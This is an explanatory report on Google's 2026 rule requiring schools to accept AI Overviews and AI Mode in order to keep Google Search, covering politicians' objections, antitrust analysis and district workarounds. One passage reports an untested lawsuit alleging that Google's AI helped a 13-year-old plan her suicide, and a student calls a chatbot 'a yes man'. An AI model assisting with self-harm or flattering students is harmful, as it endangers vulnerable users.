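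The internal presentation from November 2020 is about winning students' loyalty early for their longer-term value. Google replied that such documents misrepresent its work, but it did not dispute that they are genuine. The presentation is good evidence that people at Google saw commercial value in reaching children at school. It is much weaker evidence about the November 2026 rule, because it is six years old and predates AI Overviews.

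The rule could send hundreds of thousands of children to other search engines, so loyalty makes sense as a motive only if Google expected most districts to accept the AI and keep Search. Google had reason to expect this. The journalist Dan Primack, whom Tsai quotes, observed that the rule came after many schools had gone "all-in on Chromebooks and Google Classroom", and called the result "tech capture." Children who use AI Overviews and AI Mode throughout school may well keep using them as adults, so the motive is plausible, but no known document connects it to this decision.

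Many critics suspected that Google was using Search to push districts into accepting AI. The timing is consistent with this, as Google announced the rule two months after New York and Los Angeles announced their moratoriums. According to Landes, whom Tsai quotes, the two are among Google's largest school clients, and both had restricted generative AI while still relying on Google Search. Under the new rule, districts can no longer do both on school-managed accounts.

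The timing fits other explanations too. Google was also responding to the anger over Gemini in Classroom, and the Associated Press linked the announcement to that backlash. Schools already had no official way to remove the AI from Search, so Google did not create the bundle in response to the bans. If Google's only aim had been to spread its AI, it would have had no reason to turn off the Gemini chatbot by default in every district, including those that had never objected to it.

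Ross argues that the rule increases the pressure on schools to accept generative AI in Search, whether or not Google intended this. To prove intent, critics would need internal evidence, such as company messages about the moratoriums sent between 2 September and 3 November, but no such messages are public.

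## The response of Mamdani, Sanders and other politicians

Google announced the rule while Americans were voting in the midterm elections, and prominent critics objected before the polls closed. Their complaints overlapped, but some focused on who should run schools and others on pressure on districts that depend on Google, the company's profits, or the effect of AI on learning.

### 3 and 4 November: the first objections

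Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, was among the first to respond. On X, she warned of the danger of letting "an unregulated monopolist" run an essential service. She wrote that several courts had already found Google liable for breaking antitrust law and that the company "remains unchastened," according to Bot Mutiny's *Google K-12 Plan Tying Search to AI Opt-In Draws Backlash, TechCrunch Reports* (2026).

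Less than an hour later, Mamdani posted a response accusing Google of using monopoly power to force AI into public schools. "No corporation should have the power to dictate how we teach our children," he wrote, adding that the purpose of public schools is to serve students, not to increase "the profit margins of Big Tech." *NYC schools' standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search* (Gould, 2026) includes the full post.

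Mamdani wrote his post at 1:57 p.m. Eastern time on 3 November, and Khan wrote hers at 1:07 p.m., according to the posting times that X encodes in each post's web address. Rogelberg mistakenly dates Mamdani's post to Wednesday, 4 November. CBS News included the mayor's accusation in a story last updated at 4:16 p.m. on 3 November, and Common Dreams' *'This Is Evil'* (2026), published that afternoon, lists his name among its tags.

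Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, apparently also objected on 3 November, since Common Dreams tagged its story with his name too. He described Google's message to schools as a threat to cut off Search if they stopped students from using AI. "That's not love," he wrote on X. "That's extortion."

By 4 November, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had accused Google of being "more concerned with forcing Gemini into schools than enabling students to succeed." On 21 October, he and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had sent nine questions about AI in schools to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet. Keith (2026) reported in *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* that they asked about Google's research into possible harms to children and its safeguards for students. The senators wanted answers by 2 November,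 the day before Google announced the rule.

Google replied to the first wave of criticism on X at about 3:25 p.m. on 3 November, in the post explaining that schools could turn on Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Search separately. It wrote that the changes gave schools "more choice, not less." One technology site headlined its report *Google offers tepid response to accusations it would hold Search hostage* (Farrell, 2026). X users attached a note to Google's post, correctly stating that schools still had no way to turn on Search without AI Mode and AI Overviews. Google's post had not addressed this.

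### 6 to 9 November: Bores and Markey

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who recently co-founded an advocacy group for AI safety, responded to Google's claim that Search and AI are too closely integrated to separate. He told Gould that bundling them was a "product choice" and "a profit maximizing one." He said that the search engine DuckDuckGo lets people opt in or out of AI and that Google could do the same, at least for children.

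On Monday, 9 November, Markey wrote to Pichai. CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* (2026) reports that he complained Google had put schools in an "impossible position" and demanded that the company reverse the policy. Markey asked whether Google would let schools switch off AI features and chatbots without losing Search. He also asked for any studies Google had on the safety of its AI tools and their effects on students' mental health.

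EconoTimes' *Markey Asks Alphabet to Keep Google Search Separate From School AI Controls* (2026) mentions no deadline for an answer. Google did not immediately comment on Markey's letter, but an Alphabet spokesperson told CBS News that the company could not provide Search to schools without its AI services. The company thus effectively refused Markey's main request but left his request for research unanswered.

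### 1 December: House Democrats and the New York City Council

On 1 December, three House Democrats led nearly 40 members of Congress in a letter asking the Justice Department and the FTC to act on the complaint (Charles, 2026, *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation*). The three were Greg Casar of Texas, Becca Balint of Vermont and Pramila Jayapal of Washington.

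The members asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Google was "using its search monopoly to entrench its AI products" and protect that monopoly from competitors. They urged the FTC to look more broadly at how large technology companies affect students, including through possible deception and breaches of data privacy law.

In a separate letter, Casar, Balint and Jayapal asked Pichai to let students use Search without AI. They also asked what data Google's education tools collect and how the company protects students from "cognitive decline, emotional dependence, and depressed academic performance." Some members-elect also wrote to Google, according to a release from Casar's office carried by Targeted News Service.

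On the same day, New York City Council member Shekar Krishnan said that he and Council Speaker Julie Menin had written to Google and would hold an oversight hearing. Parents from eight states also sued Google that day over Gemini in its education products. In its statement in ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026), Google responded mainly to the lawsuit and repeated that schools control the technology in their classrooms.

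### Public control of schools

Mamdani's argument about control has support outside politics. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, described the rule as an ultimatum to accept generative AI or remove Google from the school. In *Google Forcing AI on Students Is BS*, Mir (2026) argued that this choice belongs to schools and that everyone should have lasting controls over the tools they rely on.

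Google responded that "Schools are in control" because they can turn on any combination of the three services. That is a real gain for the Gemini chatbot, but it doesn't address the complaint about Search. Mamdani wants to control what is inside Search, while Google only lets schools turn the whole service on or off.

eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026) had pointed out in July that schools lacked a dedicated control for the generated answers. When Google designed new controls for schools, partly in response to complaints about AI, it left that one out.

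Still, "dictate how we teach our children" overstates the rule's effect. No school has to use Google's AI, and New York's own policy, read literally, already required the city to drop Google Search for students through eighth grade.

The city had been trying to keep Google Search in schools without the AI features. A schools spokesperson, Nicole Brownstein, told Gould that New York had disabled the Gemini chatbot and AI Mode on the Chromebooks it issues to students. AI Overviews still appeared, and the city had asked Google to turn them off. If Google had agreed, Mamdani could have kept both his moratorium and the search engine. Google's new rule forces him to give up one of them, at least on student accounts.

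### Coercion through dependence

When Sanders accused Google of extortion and Markey described an "impossible position," both assumed that schools would find it hard to give up Google Search. The threat to withdraw it would carry little weight if schools could replace it quickly. The House members assumed the same when they accused Google of trying to "strong-arm" schools and of using its dominance to "coerce" them.

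New York's schools depend heavily on Google. City officials told Gould that the school system has 1.3 million Chromebooks, about 500,000 assigned to individual students and 800,000 kept in schools. TechCrunch, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, concluded that changing search engines "isn't a simple fix" for millions of students who must use Google's tools.

However, much of this dependence is on products the rule doesn't affect. A school that rejects AI loses Google Search but keeps its Chromebooks and Google Classroom. Markey's argument is more careful than Sanders's on this point, because he objected specifically to tying a key research resource to AI tools he considers potentially dangerous.

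Google has not conceded that it is pressuring anyone. It says it cannot separate the products, so a school that rejects AI also rejects Search. Bores's comparison with DuckDuckGo weakens that claim, since DuckDuckGo does offer the choice. But it also weakens the charge of coercion, because schools could use DuckDuckGo instead. The amount of pressure therefore depends on how well the substitutes work in a classroom and how hard they are to install. A small district with one or two technicians may feel it more than New York does.

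Sanders's word "extortion" is a loose description of what Google is doing. Google is threatening to withdraw its own product, and Sanders did not accuse it of demanding money. Whether a dominant company may attach such a condition to its product is a question for antitrust law, regardless of whether the label fits.

### Profit

Mamdani and Bores both attributed the rule to profit. Google did not answer that charge directly. It said it was responding to educators who had asked for more control and worried about students using AI to avoid schoolwork.

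Bores argues that Google could offer Search without generated answers, and that it refuses because the bundle earns more. The first claim is better supported, since Google's "Web" filter shows that it can. The second does not follow from the first. José Antonio Bowen, a consultant on classroom technology and former president of Goucher College, suggested to Rogelberg that integrating AI across products "surely" cuts Google's internal costs. That would also be a profit motive, but a more ordinary one than winning children over to AI.

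Schools are worth money to Google and its partners. Rogelberg reports that the global Chromebook market is worth $14 billion and that education accounted for 60% of it as of 2025. Other companies make most Chromebooks, so the market's size is a poor guide to Google's own income from schools, and it doesn't show what Google would gain from this rule.

Even good evidence of a profit motive would not show whether the rule is bad for students. Google also profits from products that schools find useful, and Mamdani's own schools rely on them. His argument is more persuasive when he says that a company with a financial interest in AI should not decide whether a school can search without it.

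### Harm to learning

Blumenthal complained that Google had put its AI ahead of students' success. Taken literally, the phrase "forcing Gemini into schools" is wrong about the Gemini chatbot, which schools can leave off, but closer to the truth about the Gemini models behind AI Mode.

Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist and former teacher, told Rogelberg that he could guess at the business reasons for pushing people to use AI. "But from a pure learning angle, why?" he asked.

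Google replied in its post on X that it is changing the AI itself. It promised that both AI Mode and AI Overviews would guide students through problems step by step instead of giving "quick answers to schoolwork." This is more specific than early accounts of Guided Learning in Search, and it suggests that AI Overviews will stay on students' results pages in an altered form. If the change works, it would address part of the worry about homework, but it would do less for a teacher who wants students to compare several web pages and judge for themselves which to trust.

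The rule's effect on students' exposure to AI is more mixed than the critics imply. Search will be off until a school turns it on, so a district that does nothing will have less of Google's AI on its student accounts than before. Students will still be exposed where administrators accept the bundle. The harm that Blumenthal fears would fall on students in districts that would have chosen Search without AI if Google had offered it, and nobody knows how many such districts there are.

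The House members made a weaker case. They accused Google of "forcing Guided Learning into Google Classroom," but Google was adding it to Classroom only in schools that had already turned on Gemini. They also argued that because Google was still refining Guided Learning, it was using taxpayers' money to treat students as "guinea pigs." Software companies routinely refine products that are already in use, so this alone does not show that the tool is unsafe or that Google is experimenting on children. The lack of any published test of Guided Learning in Search is a better reason for concern. Markey's request for safety research comes closer to addressing that, and Google could answer it without changing the rule.

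### What the critics can do

The critics' powers differ a great deal, and the most quoted of them are not always the ones who can act.

| Critic | Can do without anyone's agreement | Needs others for |
|---|---|---|
| Mamdani | Set AI policy for city schools through his chancellor, including which search engine students use | Education contracts, on which the Panel for Educational Policy votes |
| Sanders, Blumenthal and Markey | Question Google publicly and introduce bills | Formal hearings, subpoenas and new laws |
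| Casar, Balint and Jayapal | Ask agencies to investigate and introduce bills | Formal hearings, subpoenas and new laws |
| Menin and Krishnan | Question Google publicly and propose city legislation | Passing city laws |
| Bores | Question Google publicly and introduce state bills | Passing state laws |
| Khan | Speak and write as a private citizen | Any official action |

Of these politicians, Mamdani can act fastest. Before Google's change takes effect, he can keep Search off, switch students to a competitor or loosen the moratorium, but he cannot make Google build the version of Search he wants. On 6 November, his education officials were still working out how the rule would affect their schools and were contacting Google to discuss it.

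The City Council does not run the schools, but it can question Google in public. It had already arranged for companies to testify on the dangers of AI at a hearing on 5 October, and Google chose Alice Friend, a policy director, to appear. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, reported that another company, SpaceXAI, had received a subpoena but would probably not send anyone. If the Council held a hearing on the school rule, it could ask a Google executive about the company's claim about integration, provided Google sent one.

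The election gives Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027, including the committee chairs, who decide most hearings. Markey sits on the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Targeted News Service, so he can ask for one directly. A hearing could take place around the time Google plans to make the change. A law would almost certainly take longer, because a bill has to pass both houses and then needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

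Republican support would make a law more likely. Hawley's letter with Blumenthal shows that concern about Google's AI in schools is bipartisan, but Hawley signed it before the rule existed, so it isn't evidence of his view of the rule. The parties had also worked together on regulating Google's search results. In July, Reason's *This bipartisan Senate bill would make your Google search results less useful* (2026) attacked one such proposal, made more than three months before the school rule.

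The Justice Department and the FTC can investigate without a new law, but the House members can only ask them to. State attorneys general can also bring antitrust cases. Three days after the announcement, Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, told Gould that she expected "the Attorney General's office and other places" to investigate soon. Her prediction rested on her view that the rule breaks antitrust law.

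## The accusation of monopoly power and antitrust law

Mamdani and Khan treated the school rule as an abuse of monopoly power. A federal court has ruled that Google illegally kept a monopoly in search. No court has decided the separate question of whether Google may make schools take its AI along with Search.

### The 2024 ruling on Google Search

American law allows a company to have a monopoly, but Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, makes it illegal to gain or keep one by shutting out competitors instead of offering something better.

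The Justice Department and nearly every state sued Google under that law in 2020. Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled against the company in August 2024 after a nine-week trial. "Google is a monopolist, and it has acted as one to maintain its monopoly," he wrote, a line the Department of Justice (2025) quoted when it announced the remedies a year later.

The illegal conduct was a set of contracts under which Google paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make it the default search engine. Mehta (2025) recalled in *United States v. Google LLC* that half of all American searches went through these defaults. Rivals therefore lacked the searches and user data they needed to improve. Google's share of searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020.

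Mehta wrote that the case was "about Google's distribution agreements with third parties, not its product design." He did not rule on schools or on how Google designs its results page. He found that Google had the best search engine in the industry and that this partly explained its success.

Khan's statement that several courts had found against Google is correct. A second federal judge, Leonie Brinkema, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in tools for online advertising. In September 2026 she declined to break the company up, a decision Vaheesan (2026) criticized in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. The school rule still needs its own analysis, because a company that has broken antitrust law can set lawful conditions on its products.

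### Whether the 2025 remedies reach schools

In September 2025, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement. He ordered it to share some search data with competitors and limited its default deals to one year. By then, chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. In the sentence most useful to critics of the school rule, he wrote that Google could not be allowed to "leverage its dominance in general search to the GenAI product space."

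The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which Mehta signed on 5 December, turns that principle into specific bans. Google may not make a licence for any of its applications depend on the display or use of a Google "GenAI Product". The definition covers any feature or tool that uses generative AI and whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics. The judgment lists the Gemini app as an example. AI Mode easily fits the definition, and AI Overviews probably do too.

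In a September brief, Google (2025) called the government's proposals on generative AI "vastly overbroad." Mehta narrowed some of the government's demands but declined "the relaxed injunctive relief Google proposes" for AI products, according to May (2025) in *US judge enters final judgment in DOJ search monopolization suit against Google*.

The judgment's ban on conditional licences is a poor fit for what Google is doing to schools, although the ban seems to describe it when read alone. The ban applies to devices sold in the United States, but the judgment defines "device" to exclude anything that runs ChromeOS, the operating system on Chromebooks. A district could rely on the ban only for other machines, such as Windows laptops and iPads. Google could also argue that an administrator who turns on a website for students is not licensing an application.

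| Term in the judgment | Who benefits | Effect on the school rule |
|---|---|---|
| No app licence may depend on using or showing Google's AI | Not specified | Arguable at best, and none on Chromebooks |
| No payment or licence may depend on refusing rivals' search engines, browsers or AI | Device makers and wireless carriers | None |
| No payment for one default setting may depend on another | Browser developers, including Apple | None |
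| Google may package its search and AI apps together if licensees can disable the parts they decline | Companies that license the package | None, unless a school counts as a licensee |
| Google must license its ranked web links | Approved competitors | Indirect |

The fourth term gives phone makers something close to the switch that schools want. The last term could also help schools, because a competitor that licenses Google's links may choose which parts of the results to show and so could offer schools the links without AI answers. However, the competitor may use Google's results for at most 40% of its searches in the first year and a falling share after that.

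Schools cannot enforce the judgment themselves. They may complain to a committee of technical experts or to Google's compliance officer, who has 30 days to report what became of the complaint. The plaintiffs, which include New York, California and Vermont, can go back to court. A state attorney general who thought the school rule broke the judgment would first have to consult the federal government and a committee of other states.

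### The appeals in late 2026

The government and Google have both appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The government wants the court to uphold the monopoly finding and to stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and other partners, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the finding thrown out. In October it argued, "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

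The two sides jointly asked for oral arguments as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing before Mehta about how to carry out the remedies. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google accused the government of demanding more than Mehta had intended.

If Google wins the appeal, critics of the school rule will lose their best evidence that Google has a monopoly. Even if the government wins, critics will still have to show that the rule itself is illegal.

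### The legal test for tying

The critics' complaint most closely resembles tying, which means supplying one product only if the customer also takes another. Herbert Hovenkamp, co-author of an antitrust treatise that Mehta often cites, gives a classic example in *Will Antitrust Law Force Google to Provide Search Without AI?* (2026), an article in his newsletter, The Monopoly Problem. A large salt producer required companies that used its salt machines for canning to buy its salt too, so other salt producers lost those customers even if their salt was cheaper.

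Under the strict form of the test, a tie is illegal if it meets four conditions:

- The two things are separate products.
- The seller has power in the market for the first.
- Customers have no real choice but to take the second.
- The arrangement affects a substantial amount of commerce in the second.

A plaintiff who proves all four does not have to show that the tie did more harm than good. Under the looser "rule of reason", the court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

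The D.C. Circuit chose the looser approach for some software in 2001, when it ruled on Microsoft's decision to build its Internet Explorer browser into Windows. The judges reasoned that courts had little experience with bundled software and that combining programs could bring real benefits, such as code that other developers could use. Makers of competing operating systems also included browsers, which suggested that customers valued the combination. The judges also worried that the strict test could punish a useful invention, because it relies on past buying habits to decide whether products are separate, and people have bought two products separately until a company first combines them.

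Microsoft still lost on other grounds. The court held that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, in part by leaving Internet Explorer out of the Windows tool for removing programs, which discouraged computer makers from installing a rival browser. Failing to provide a way to turn off a product can therefore be illegal, but in Microsoft's case it was illegal because it helped keep out a competitor.

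The 2001 ruling on tying applied to platform software, such as Windows, on which other companies' programs run. Critics could argue that a search page is not a platform. Google could reply that the court's reasons apply equally to Search, since rival search engines are also adding AI. If a court agreed, Google could defend the bundle by pointing to its benefits, including Guided Learning.

### One product or two

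Mehta has already considered whether AI Overviews are separate from Search. In March 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he dismissed a lawsuit by two newspaper publishers, Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers. He explained in his *Memorandum Opinion* that two products are separate if enough customers want them separately to make it efficient to supply them that way. He found it hard to imagine demand for one type of Google result apart from demand for Search as a whole. He reasoned that if Overviews were a separate product, every other type of result on the page might be one too.

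Schools have evidence, which the publishers lacked, of separate demand for Search without AI Overviews. New York, Los Angeles and Fairfax County all tried to remove the Overviews, and Google's "Web" filter already shows only links. Google's best answer is that a few districts with unusual needs do not constitute a market, and that most people who use Search have never asked for a version without Overviews.

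AI Mode is easier to separate from Search than AI Overviews are. In a footnote, Mehta wrote that Gemini "may very well be a separate product" because Google had launched it as a chatbot to compete with ChatGPT and it did not appear on the results page. He wrote that AI Overviews were "not a chatbot". Two months later, Google put a box under the Overviews that takes users into AI Mode. Schools could argue that Google has now attached a chatbot to its search engine, while Google could argue that the change shows chat is now an ordinary part of searching.

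### Market power and the pressure on schools

Market power is the easiest condition for the critics to prove, as long as the 2024 ruling stands. Mehta found that Google had "no true competitor" even though Bing and DuckDuckGo existed, which weakens the argument Google may make that schools can use them instead. The ruling does not cover school technology. Google's large share of school laptops is evidence that schools depend on it, but no court has found that it has an illegal monopoly in that market.

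The Supreme Court has described coercion as forcing a buyer to take something that the buyer "did not want at all" or would rather have bought elsewhere. Google has openly said that schools cannot have Search without its AI, and New York and Los Angeles are good examples of buyers that did not want the AI at all.

Google would reply that it isn't forcing schools to buy anything. Schools pay no separate price for Search, so the AI adds nothing to their bill. The 2024 case weakens this defence, since Mehta found that Google had a monopoly in general search even though people search for free. But he was strict about what counts as a purchase when he dismissed the newspapers' tying claim, and a school that pays nothing might struggle to show that it bought two products.

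Schools can also switch search engines more easily than the public. Google's default contracts worked because most people keep the search engine that comes with their device. A school administrator can change the default for every student. If the replacement works well in class, it will be hard to show that Google left the school no choice.

### Harm to competitors

Hovenkamp thinks the tying claim fails because the schools that object do not want AI from anyone. In *Jefferson Parish* (1984), the Supreme Court reasoned that forcing a buyer to take something the buyer would not have bought from any seller does not harm competition, because no other seller loses a sale. *The Monopoly Problem* compares the schools to a customer who wants a bakery to leave the nuts off its brownies. The customer may be unhappy, but no rival nut seller has lost business. Courts have likewise refused to find illegal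 tying when a cable company sells 230 channels to someone who wants 10.

New York and Los Angeles, the districts with the loudest complaint, cannot easily argue that Google is keeping them from a competitor's AI, because New York bans AI for most of its students and Los Angeles for all of them. A district that wanted to use Google's links with another company's AI tutor would have a better case. Hovenkamp accepts that a wish to use a different AI "might lead to an antitrust claim under appropriate conditions."

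Google's rule would allow even that district to install the other tutor. The district would have to show that students ignored the tutor because AI Mode was already on the search page. Few rivals compete for younger children in any case. A district that refuses the bundle will probably send its students to another search engine, which gives Google's competitors more business.

The House Democrats make a broader charge, that Google is using AI to protect its search monopoly. This resembles the part of the Microsoft case that the government won. Chatbots may replace search engines, and if Google answers students' questions inside Search, they have less reason to try a rival chatbot. Mehta found in 2025 that AI Overviews had "potentially strengthened" Google's position, and that American searches had risen by 1.5% to 2% since their introduction.

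The theory avoids Hovenkamp's objection because it concerns future competition for search, regardless of what a particular school wants today. But it needs evidence about students in schools, and there is none yet. Researchers could follow students with and without AI in Search and record which chatbots they later choose for themselves.

### The publishers' complaint about AI Overviews

Publishers have a similar grievance. Google uses their articles to train its AI and write the summaries, but a publisher that refuses risks losing its place near the top of the search results. According to *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI* (Singh, 2026), publishers can block other AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, without losing search traffic. Google, however, uses the same crawlers for Search and AI training.

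Mehta has rejected this complaint four times. In the 2025 remedies decision, he refused to order Google to give publishers more choice, because the request was unrelated to the illegal default contracts. He then dismissed the newspapers' lawsuit in March 2026 and, in September, lawsuits by the education company Chegg and by Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*. Penske had argued directly that Google tied AI Overviews to Search, but Singh reports that Mehta again saw them as one integrated product.

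The publishers also lost because they supply material to Google instead of buying from it. They expected visitors in return for their articles, but Mehta ruled that "an expectation is not an agreement" (quoted in Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*). Schools would not have this problem, since they receive both the search engine and the AI. But they would face Mehta's view that the two are one product, and a request for a way to turn off the AI looks much like the publishers' request to opt out.

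Singh argues that these rulings rejected particular legal theories and left room for others. One such theory would treat Google as a dominant buyer that uses its power over publishers to get their work for AI without paying. Singh thinks the government is better placed than private companies to bring such a case. The buyer theory would not help a school, which has nothing to sell to Google.

### Legal action over the school rule

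Few lawyers have publicly applied antitrust law to the rule itself, and they disagree. Hovenkamp sees no violation, while Zephyr Teachout, the Fordham law professor, thinks the rule is illegal and expects investigations. Hovenkamp explains his reasoning in more detail and follows the tying cases closely. Teachout's prediction could still come true, because an agency can investigate without knowing whether it would win. No regulator is known to have brought a case over the rule by 6 December.

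The parents who sued Google on 1 December also allege that it used its "monopoly position in the education space" to coerce schools into taking its AI. Tech Justice Law announced the case, which is before a federal court in Texas, in *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026). Mehta's ruling covered a different market, so the parents would have to prove this monopoly themselves.

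Most of the announcement is about defective products and harm to children, and one of the lawyers described the case as "fundamentally" about civil rights. The parents want the court to make Google disable AI throughout its education products, which goes well beyond an off switch in Search. They could win on safety or privacy without proving anything about competition. If the court reaches the tying question, it does not have to follow Mehta's view that Search and AI Overviews are one product, because one federal trial judge's ruling does not bind another.

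## School boards and parents in New York, Los Angeles and other districts

Lawsuits and investigations may take years, but schools have only until early 2027 to decide whether to accept Google's terms. By 6 December, the two largest districts were still using Google Search but had found ways to remove AI from their students' searches without Google's help.

### New York finds a workaround

New York had first asked Google to turn off AI Overviews for its students. Google refused to take AI out of students' searches, Zimmer reports.

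On 3 December, Chancellor Samuels said the city had turned off the AI features in Google Search anyway. "We are taking a stand," he said. He cited the value of "productive struggle," much the same reason as for the moratorium. Zimmer describes the method only as a workaround the city is using for now. It is unclear whether the workaround also covers high school students, who are outside the main ban.

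The workaround lets the city keep Search without breaking its policy of removing any product whose AI it cannot turn off, but probably only until Google's change takes effect.

Samuels had already called the rule "an ultimatum" and said the school system would "look at other options," according to *Lausd blocks Google AI overview on student computers* (Hunt, 2026). Those options include other search engines, but officials have not set a date for a decision.

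Some parents want the city to go much further. Kelly Clancy, who belongs to a coalition seeking a total ban on AI in the city's schools, told Gould this was the perfect time to work out "how we wean ourselves off of Google." She admitted a complete break would be "incredibly difficult" and thought Google was counting on that. Her three children have to use Google Classroom for homework and remote learning. She suggested teaching children the basics of research and spending money on school libraries and books instead of Google.

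Replacing the search engine would do little to achieve this. Clancy's children would still need Classroom, and dropping Search would not free any money for books because schools do not pay separately for it. Her argument is stronger as a point about bargaining, because a city that depends on Google for laptops, documents and homework cannot easily resist when Google changes the terms of any one product.

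Naveed Hasan, a member of the panel that votes on the city's education contracts, proposed a more limited remedy. He told Gould that the city should consider contract terms requiring companies to get its permission before changing software it has already bought. Such terms could prevent surprises like the new Gemini tab in Classroom. They might not cover Search, which Google treats as an additional service outside its core education package, unless the city specifically negotiated to include it.

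### Los Angeles removes AI Overviews without an announcement

Los Angeles acted before New York and said much less about it. On 9 November, the district said only that it was reviewing Google's announcement (Yu, 2026, *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*).

The school board's AI committee met on Friday, 13 November. Its chair, Kelly Gonez, called the rule a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage." She said it was no coincidence that Google had acted after the two largest districts restricted AI, but her only evidence was the timing, which other explanations also fit. *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) quotes her remarks.

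Several members of the Los Angeles chapter of the parents' group Schools Beyond Screens also spoke at the meeting. By Monday, 16 November, AI Overviews had disappeared from Google searches on the district's devices. Bridie Lee, a chapter leader, said, "It was the talk of the playground" (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026, *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI*, Associated Press).

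The district had told nobody about the change. The chapter asked parents to film their children's laptop screens, and the videos showed search results without the summaries. When the campaigners contacted the district, it confirmed the change but did not tell them how it had been done or how long it would last. The district later told the Associated Press that it had "temporarily suspended" AI Overviews to keep students' experiences "age-appropriate and safe."

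Merod seems to give an earlier date, writing on 1 December that Los Angeles had reportedly used a third-party app to block AI Overviews "since" introducing its restrictions in September. She may have meant only that the blocking began at some point after the restrictions. The mid-November date has better support. It comes from parents who saw the summaries disappear, and it fits the district's earlier instruction to students not to interact with them, which would have been unnecessary if they were already hidden. Hunt dates the change to the week of 30 November, which must be too late because the Associated Press had reported it on 25 November.

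The order of events suggests that the parents or the committee persuaded the district to act, but the district has not said so. If it was responding to the meeting, it had only a weekend to do so. A change across a district with hundreds of thousands of students usually takes longer to prepare, so the technology staff may already have been working on it. The Associated Press thought the district had probably used a third-party tool, which would make a quick change easier.

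Hunt writes that, according to the district, the suspension covers most but not all students, AI Mode also remains off, and Google played no part in the change, although the district and Google are talking. Hunt does not say where the district gave these details. Lee told parents' supporters and the press, "we won!" The campaign had won a temporary suspension by the district, but Google's rule remained in place.

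### Parents' groups

Schools Beyond Screens is a national group with local chapters that campaigns for limits on classroom technology. Its founder, Lila Byock, called the rule "bullying" and a "hostile ultimatum," according to LA School Report. She said that educational value, "not shareholder value," must determine which technology students use.

Lindsay Berger, whose children are 7 and 13, founded the group's chapter in the North Shore school district on Long island, New York. In *Google says schools must use AI or lose search* (Mongelli, 2026), she said that the dangers of AI in schools outweighed the benefits of having Google as the search engine, and that her instinct was to let children use a different one. Lee, by contrast, celebrated a change that let students keep Google without the summaries. NPR noted that even campaigners who want less technology in schools recognise that losing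 Google would cause problems for teachers.

The street protests were small. On 11 November, about 30 parents, educators and students demonstrated outside Google's Chicago office, according to TechSpot's *Chicago schools tell Google they'd rather lose Search* (2026). Another protest took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Reese Mackey, a high school junior, said in Chicago that students were owed lessons and feedback from the people the district had hired, not from a bot that acted as "a yes man."

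The day after Google announced the rule, the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina sued the company, alleging that its AI helped her plan her suicide on a Chromebook issued by her school. No court has yet tested the allegation. NPR identifies the product as the Gemini chatbot, while Gould identifies it as AI Mode. The difference matters because, under the new rule, a district that wants Search can refuse the chatbot but not AI Mode.

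### Chicago and Long Island consider their options

Chicago's school district had recently blocked students from generative AI tools such as Gemini. A spokesperson said the district was now "actively exploring all options to independently suppress" AI Overviews and would "look to other search solutions" if it could not offer Google Search without them. Its first choice was to keep Google and hide the AI, as Los Angeles did a few days later. TechSpot's headline, that Chicago would rather lose Search than accept AI, makes the fallback sound like a final decision.

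Three Village, a smaller district on Long Island, already used a separate tool to disable the AI in Google Search. Deidre Rubenstrunk, its executive director of technology, feared that the new terms would take that ability away and expose the youngest children to AI before their teachers had introduced it. She told Mongelli that Google had "a vested business interest" in people using its AI, but that decisions about students should belong to the district. The district's technology committee planned to review the terms later in November.

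A Google spokesperson told Mongelli that administrators could still turn AI features on or off for different grades or groups of students. This partly addresses Rubenstrunk's concern, but Three Village would have to give up Google Search for its youngest students to keep AI away from them.

Marlee Rice, the technology director in South Huntington, objected to students having Gemini and Gemini Notebook "whenever, wherever" once an administrator had enabled them. Her district uses a product that gives teachers more say over AI in particular lessons, and she wanted Google to offer something similar. A setting for a whole grade would not be enough, because a teacher might want students to use AI for a coding exercise but not for an essay.

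The Oyster Bay-East Norwich district had received no "tangible update" from Google, and its superintendent, Francesco Ianni, thought it premature to speculate about the effects without clear information from the company and direction from the state.

### Administrators who are open to AI

Some school leaders want students to use AI, which makes Google's terms easier for them to accept. Kenneth Bossert, superintendent in Great Neck and president of New York State's council of school superintendents, told Mongelli that students would encounter AI in their daily lives, "so it has to be part of our curriculum." He described most Long Island districts as cautious but prudent.

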